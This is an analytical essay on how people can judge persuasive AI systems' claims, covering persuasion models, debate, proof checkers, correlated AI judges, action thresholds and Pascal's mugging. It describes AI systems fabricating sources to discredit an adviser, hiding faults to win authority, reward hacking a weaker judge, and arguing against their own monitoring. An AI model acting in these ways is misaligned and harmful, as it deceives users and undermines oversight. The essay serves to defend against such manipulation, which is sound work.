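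Random checks can help when a single fact tells the listener little. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. Suppose each witness gave one of three accounts, with all nine combinations equally likely. The judge asks the lawyer to state what each witness said, picks one witness at random, and rejects the claim if the lawyer misdescribed that testimony. If the testimonies agree, the lawyer has to misdescribe at least one, so the judge catches the lie half the time. With this rule, the judge errs in 1/6 of cases, compared with 2/3 if the judge rejected every such claim.

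Rejecting every argument is sometimes the best rule. Suppose a speaker claims that two facts match, each fact has three or more equally likely values, and the listener can check only one of them. No rule makes fewer mistakes than rejecting every speaker, because mismatches are more common than matches and seeing one fact gives no hint about whether the other is the same. With three values, this rule has an error rate of 1/3, and Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the best rule for any problem with two facts has an error rate of at most 1/3. A moral argument may be similar if the user can check only one factual premise and that premise would be true whether or not the conclusion was.

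These error rates count a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad, but the model can also weight them differently. Suppose hiring an unsuitable worker is 100 times as bad as rejecting a suitable one. In the first example, the best threshold then rises from 2/3 to about 0.99. The employer turns away about 96 percent of suitable workers, and the total loss from both kinds of error is only 2 percent lower than if it rejected everyone. When a wrong hire is this harmful and the employer can make only one check, rejecting everyone is simpler and nearly as good.

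In the 2006 model, the speaker chooses which evidence to show, as an AI system usually does. Five independent facts are each equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener wants to say yes only if at least three do, but the speaker has time to show only two. Always saying no is wrong half the time. Saying yes whenever the speaker shows two favourable facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, because a speaker with exactly two will show them.

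The best rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both favourable facts to come from the same group. A speaker with at least three favourable facts can always meet this condition. Only four of the ten possible pairs lie within one group, so a speaker with exactly two favourable facts usually fails. This lowers the error rate to 4 in 32, or 12.5 percent, even though the speaker still chooses the evidence and the listener sees no more of it than before.

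These models don't fully support the idea that people need to commit in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein found that when the listener can only say yes or no and there are finitely many possible cases, a rational listener would be willing to follow the best rule even without a commitment. A commitment can still help a listener whose judgment the speaker might distort, a possibility the models leave out.

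With three choices, it can help even a perfectly rational listener. Glazer and Rubinstein's example is abstract, but it could describe a company deciding whether to give an AI system wide authority, limited authority or none. There is a 60 percent chance that the system has a fault it could disclose, and the system always prefers more authority. The company gains 1 by giving limited authority to a faulty system or wide authority to a sound one. It loses 1 by giving wide authority to a faulty system or limited authority to a sound one, and gets 0 if it gives none.

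The company does best by promising limited authority to systems that disclose a fault and none to the rest. Faulty systems then disclose, and the company averages 0.6. But when a system discloses nothing, the company knows it is sound and would like to give it wide authority. If systems expected the company to do that, faulty ones would hide their faults, and the average would fall to 0.2. A firm commitment therefore raises the average by 0.4, even though it means refusing sound systems.

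In both models, the evidence the listener sees is always genuine. An AI system that could forge a document or hide a flaw from an expert would weaken all of these rules. The models make a strong case against refusing claims that someone can partly check, but they help much less with claim (c), where the decisive premises may be impossible to check.

### What refusal costs

The rule's simplest drawback is that the user misses true warnings. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who dismisses an AI system's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen when the system objects. Later the system falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Had the politician followed the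 never-update rule throughout, they would have ignored both warnings. The state would still have had to pay for the repairs, but the politician might have kept the adviser.

If an AI system is right about a moral claim, people who follow the rule could lose a great deal by ignoring its argument. Bentham's Bulldog argues that most of the future's possible value may depend on difficult moral questions that people are unlikely to answer correctly by themselves. If AI systems found the answers, people might still not believe them, just as they seldom take expert testimony seriously on questions that observation can't settle. This counts against the rule only to the extent that such systems would find correct answers, which is hard to test.

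Refusing to listen to the system directly may not keep its arguments out. In the story about the adviser, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes a critical report, and constituents send angry emails. The system fabricated the report, and some of the emails are synthetic. When the politician asks for the other side, the system supplies the weakest counterarguments. All six sources that seem to confirm the claim trace back in some way to the system.

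Suppose each source, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the politician initially sees a 1 percent chance that the adviser is disloyal. If the six sources were independent, their combined ratio would be 3⁶, or 729, and the probability would rise to 88 percent. If they all repeat one source, the ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to about 3 percent. A politician who never reads anything from the system but still trusts staff and reports may wrongly treat the six as independent, and could end up more misled than someone who read the original argument and recognised it in the other sources.

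To prevent this, the rule would have to cover everyone who might have relied on an AI system, which could soon be almost everybody. McKenna worries that persuasive AI could let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. One person's refusal to use AI would do little to stop that, because their friends, newspapers and opponents would still get their arguments from the same supply.

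Never updating on an AI's arguments is also a disadvantage when rivals do listen. The LessWrong post predicts that people who distrust very capable future systems will act more slowly and lose out to those who trust them, but it gives no measurements. A commenter was doubtful because human technical advisers often have biases too, such as exaggerating threats in their field, and have some influence over politicians without being extremely persuasive. The commenter found the story plausible only for systems that are superintelligent at persuasion or at making decisions. The comparison with advisers is fair for present systems, but a system can create competitive pressure without being extraordinarily persuasive, as long as its advice is usually good and a rival uses it.

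The earlier figures show how this pressure could build up. Suppose an organisation gets 100 ordinary recommendations, where a mistake causes a loss of 5, and one grave recommendation, where a mistake causes a loss of 100. The strong persuader's other figures are unchanged, except that in the last column only half of its grave recommendations are right, perhaps because it has saved its lies for them.

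| Policy | Total gain if 90% of grave recommendations are right | Total gain if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to everything | 32.4 | −4.0 |
| Ignore everything | 0 | 0 |
| Listen only to ordinary recommendations | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Ignoring everything beats listening to everything only in the last column, and listening selectively beats both in each case. This assumes the organisation can tell a grave recommendation from an ordinary one, which may be hard if a system reaches a drastic result through many small steps.

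Even when total refusal would be a better policy than listening to everything, an organisation that adopts it may not last long enough to benefit. Until the grave recommendation arrives, a rival that listens to everything gains about 0.4 from each ordinary recommendation, while the refuser gains nothing and may lose its customers or voters. If the rival then makes an irreversible mistake, the damage may spread beyond the rival.

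## Narrower rules for AI claims that cannot be fully checked

Listening selectively came out best in that comparison because the organisation could tell grave recommendations from ordinary ones. Real users can't always do this, but they can often check part of a claim, hear the case against it, learn more about its source, or hold off acting until they know more. Rules built on these steps give up fewer benefits than total refusal and are safer than simple deference, though each can fail.

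### Proof checkers and what they leave unchecked

With a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes every step of a proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. Readers who trust the kernel don't need to trust the author, so it makes no difference whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or from an AI system that nobody understands. If claim (a) comes with such a proof, the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

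That doubt can be serious. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses Lean versions of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. One version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. Another swaps two phrases in the claim that there is one point where the function is at least as large as everywhere else. The result is only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the point itself qualifies. Current programs for translating mathematics into Lean accept both faulty versions as valid output, along with the correct one.

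*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) treats this as the most common way such translations fail. Its instructions to the AI translator forbid adding assumptions, proving a weaker result, and choosing conditions that nothing satisfies, which would make a theorem true only because it applies to nothing.

Mistranslation is also more likely when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proof steps into Lean and checks them. Experts found unfaithful translations of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps (2 percent) and 22 out of 117 incorrect ones (19 percent). In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out an operation so that two matrices no longer fitted together. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the tool kept revising it until the slip was gone. If all 22 mistranslated errors and every correct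 step had passed the kernel, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5. A more reliable kernel wouldn't help, because it would still be checking the unfaithful translation.

It is therefore safer for people to write or approve the formal statement before the system starts the proof. They then have to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that a formal proof can reach the same conclusion as the accompanying paper by a different argument, so even a valid proof of a faithful statement doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

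The same approach helps a little with the other claims. A depositor can compare the figures in claim (b) with the bank's published accounts, and a philosopher can check whether the conclusion of claim (c) follows from its premises. The danger is that people will trust the whole argument because parts of it passed. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its steps, people have verified nine, and they give the tenth, a moral premise, a 30 percent chance of being true. The argument then has a 30 percent chance of being sound, however carefully they checked the other nine.

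### Debate between AI systems

Someone who can check individual steps may still not know which ones to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to point them out. Two systems argue for different answers in short turns, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Since one system's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

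In their mathematical model, a judge working alone can settle questions whose answers have short proofs. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle a much larger class of questions, such as who wins a complicated board game. In a small experiment, a program's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from six pixels rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose the pixels.

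*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might go over a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The program's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. Their disagreement is then about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program. A debate over claim (b) might similarly narrow to whether the bank has insured a particular set of bonds against rising interest rates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows in theory that a judge may need to inspect only a small part of what the debaters write.

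The method can fail when an argument is too complex to refute. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest system presents an argument with 100 steps, one of them wrong, and neither system can find the error. The honest system knows that the conclusion is false and therefore that some step is wrong. But if it has to name that step, it can only guess, and it has a 99% chance of picking a sound one.

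Brown-Cohen and colleagues change which system has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each part a probability. The prover must then pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither system can find the error, the prover can't show that any estimate is wrong, and it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than its opponent.

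As a result, some correct arguments lose too. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability of 99 percent instead of 100, the probability of the whole argument drops from 100 percent to about 37. Correcting any one estimate barely helps. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes, such as one that rests on several separate tests. A long chain of moral premises, which claim (c) might need, would often fail this requirement. The first version of the proof also had an error in its main theorem, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

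### What people and AI judges learn from debates

Experiments on human judges give debate modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three short turns each. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy showed no clear change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

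The debate group started lower, so its 16-point gain overstates the advantage; the two groups finished about 9 points apart. Accuracy of 57.6 percent is also weak evidence, because guessing would be right half the time. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Confidence-weighted votes from people who had judged separately did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent accuracy, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Discussing the debate with other judges added nothing.

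Rhetorical tricks can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. This moved verdicts an average of 8.6 points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. However, training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

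Google DeepMind researchers saw something like this when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked about 2 percentage points higher, at 74.7 percent, and stayed high for longer. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit its replies to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain real errors.

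Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems. In three of the pairs, a critic helped the weaker model to judge answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which may be the most practical finding for someone consulting an AI system. A user could ask a different system for one critique of the proof in claim (a), then have a mathematician examine the disputed step.

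Using AI judges to save people's time is riskier. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Someone who can't follow either side's argument may still be able to compare the sources. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. A user can look for the same kinds of evidence when an AI system disagrees with a human specialist or another system.

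- The experts' arguments. A novice can seldom judge the technical statements but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies as well, though he warns that practised debaters can produce them without knowing more. AI systems write quickly and smoothly about everything, so these signs are worth nothing when judging them.
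- Agreement from other experts, which adds weight only if they would have noticed a mistake.
- Assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is testing by an organisation independent of its developer.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of cancer drugs. Of those that drug companies sponsored, 5 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those with non-profit sponsors. A developer's report on its own system calls for similar caution.
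- Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice can get.

Goldman uses track records to explain how a novice can check an expert. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Claim (b) will become checkable in this way within two years, but claim (c) may never be. For claim (d), a user can set the system's assurance aside and look at independent tests, the developer's interests and the system's past conduct.

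*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that evidence of this sort reliably leads novices to better-justified judgments. Goldman himself saw a problem with biases that affect a whole field, because every expert a novice consults may share them. AI systems trained on much the same text are likely to have this problem too.

### Why agreement among copies counts for little

To show the limits of agreement as evidence, Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a follower is equally likely to agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

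AI models are seldom exact followers of one another, so their agreement usually adds something. The correlation ρ between their errors measures the overlap, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger than that, so the n opinions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

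independent ones. Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Asking more copies hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

Measured correlations can be even higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used panels of copies of one model to judge answer quality. For Qwen3 models, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97, so ten copies were worth less than 1.1 independent judges. For MiniMax models, it was about 0.7, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

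In the earlier example, one endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 19 raised a claim's probability from 1 to 16 percent. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to roughly 27 percent, if we treat them as 1.2 independent opinions. Two independent sources of the same quality would raise it to 78 percent.

Combining verdicts from different companies' models can improve accuracy very little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions that one judging model got confidently wrong, according to the answer key. The middle verdict of three other models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer on 82 of them, though the key may be mistaken on some. Using different models still seems to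 help when they discuss a question. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while panels of seven copies of the same model became slightly less accurate.

For claim (a), a mathematician's independent check of the proof is therefore far better evidence than agreement from ten more copies of the system that wrote it. Agreement between copies is least useful for claim (d), because copies of an untrustworthy system would probably all report that it is trustworthy.

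### A threshold for action

After all this, a user may be left with a probability well short of certainty. They can believe what the evidence supports and still set a separate standard for acting on it. As before, acting is worthwhile when the odds that the claim is true exceed L / G, the ratio of the loss if it is false to the gain if it is true. Stated as a probability p, that gives a threshold:

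act only if p > L / (G + L)

Suppose that moving savings out of the bank in claim (b) leaves a depositor 1 unit worse off if the bank survives, through trouble and lost interest, and 200 units better off if it fails. The threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. A depositor who thinks failure is 3 percent likely should move the money, even while believing the bank will probably survive. A regulator deciding whether to close the bank needs much stronger evidence. If closing a sound bank does as much harm as closing a failing one does good, the threshold is 50 percent.

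The threshold also differs between possible responses to claim (c). A 1 percent chance of a grave wrong can justify spending an evening investigating the practice, and perhaps giving it up if that is easy. It can't justify the drastic action considered earlier, which has a threshold of 99.9 percent because the possible loss is 1,000 times the possible gain. For claim (a), a mathematician loses little by exploring what the theorem would imply, but a bank could lose a lot by changing its encryption because of the claim.

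The weakness is that the system may supply G and L as well as the argument. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives an extreme example. A mugger without a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, because the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

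The mugger has lowered the threshold, L / (G + L), to about 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, a hundredth of Pascal's probability, without giving any evidence for his promise. Once Pascal commits to a probability above zero, the mugger can always name a sum large enough to bring the threshold below it. An AI system that knew its user's probability for claim (c) could do the same by raising the number of victims.

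One reply is that the probability should keep falling as the promise grows. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal says this himself when the mugger offers him 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, a larger promise never makes an offer more attractive. Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty" of this kind. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this penalty might also penalise claims of enormous stakes that are probable enough to take seriously.

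Resolving in advance to ignore the mugger works better against threats than against offers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this deals with a mugger who threatens to torture people, but that Bostrom's mugger offers a reward. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers how far it would help Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. Dismissing every offer that involves magic isn't enough either, since *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future.

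A user can reduce the danger by taking G and L from someone other than the system and limiting them before hearing the argument. If the user counts no gain the system describes as more than 1,000 times the possible loss, the threshold can't fall below about 0.1 percent. The depositor would still move the money under this limit. But the user would ignore a real danger with enormous stakes if its probability were below 0.1 percent, unless someone else gave them a reason to act.

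### Refusing on some subjects, and waiting on others

A user loses much less by ignoring the system's claims only on subjects where they carry almost no information than by ignoring all of them. The clearest case is claim (d), whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a user loses almost nothing by ignoring it. But the rule should apply only to reassurance. Admitting a fault would usually do little to help a system gain trust, so an admission deserves investigation.

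A user could extend this refusal to arguments for giving the system more authority, switching off its monitoring or keeping its advice secret, since a dishonest system would gain in each case if the user agreed. It is hard to decide which arguments this should cover, because a system could argue that an audit wastes money, or that a rival system is dangerous, without mentioning itself. It helps to ask who would benefit if the user agreed, but nearly any advice might benefit the system indirectly. The system may also be the first to notice that its monitoring really is faulty. The user can then pass the report to an engineer who can check it in other ways.

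A user can instead require a delay before actions that are hard to undo. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's influence faded with time, so a long enough delay should prevent many rash decisions. But the main benefit of a delay is what people learn in the meantime.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and acting on it gains 10 if it is true and loses 20 if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance is above 67 percent, so the user should not act yet. A specialist could spend a month running a check that every true claim passes and 80 percent of false ones fail, but the delay would reduce the gain to 9 and raise the threshold to 69 percent. A claim that passes has an 83 percent chance of being true, which is above the new threshold. Waiting for the check and acting only if the claim passes gains 2.5 on average, compared with nothing for waiting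 without a check.

A delay does the most harm when the claim is true and urgent, but a system trying to prevent checking has a strong incentive to call its claim urgent. The user should treat the urgency as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They can also decide in advance which actions require a delay, based on how hard each is to reverse. The drastic action in claim (c) would have to wait until other people had examined the argument. A depositor can move savings immediately because the move is easy to reverse and the bank might fail during a delay.
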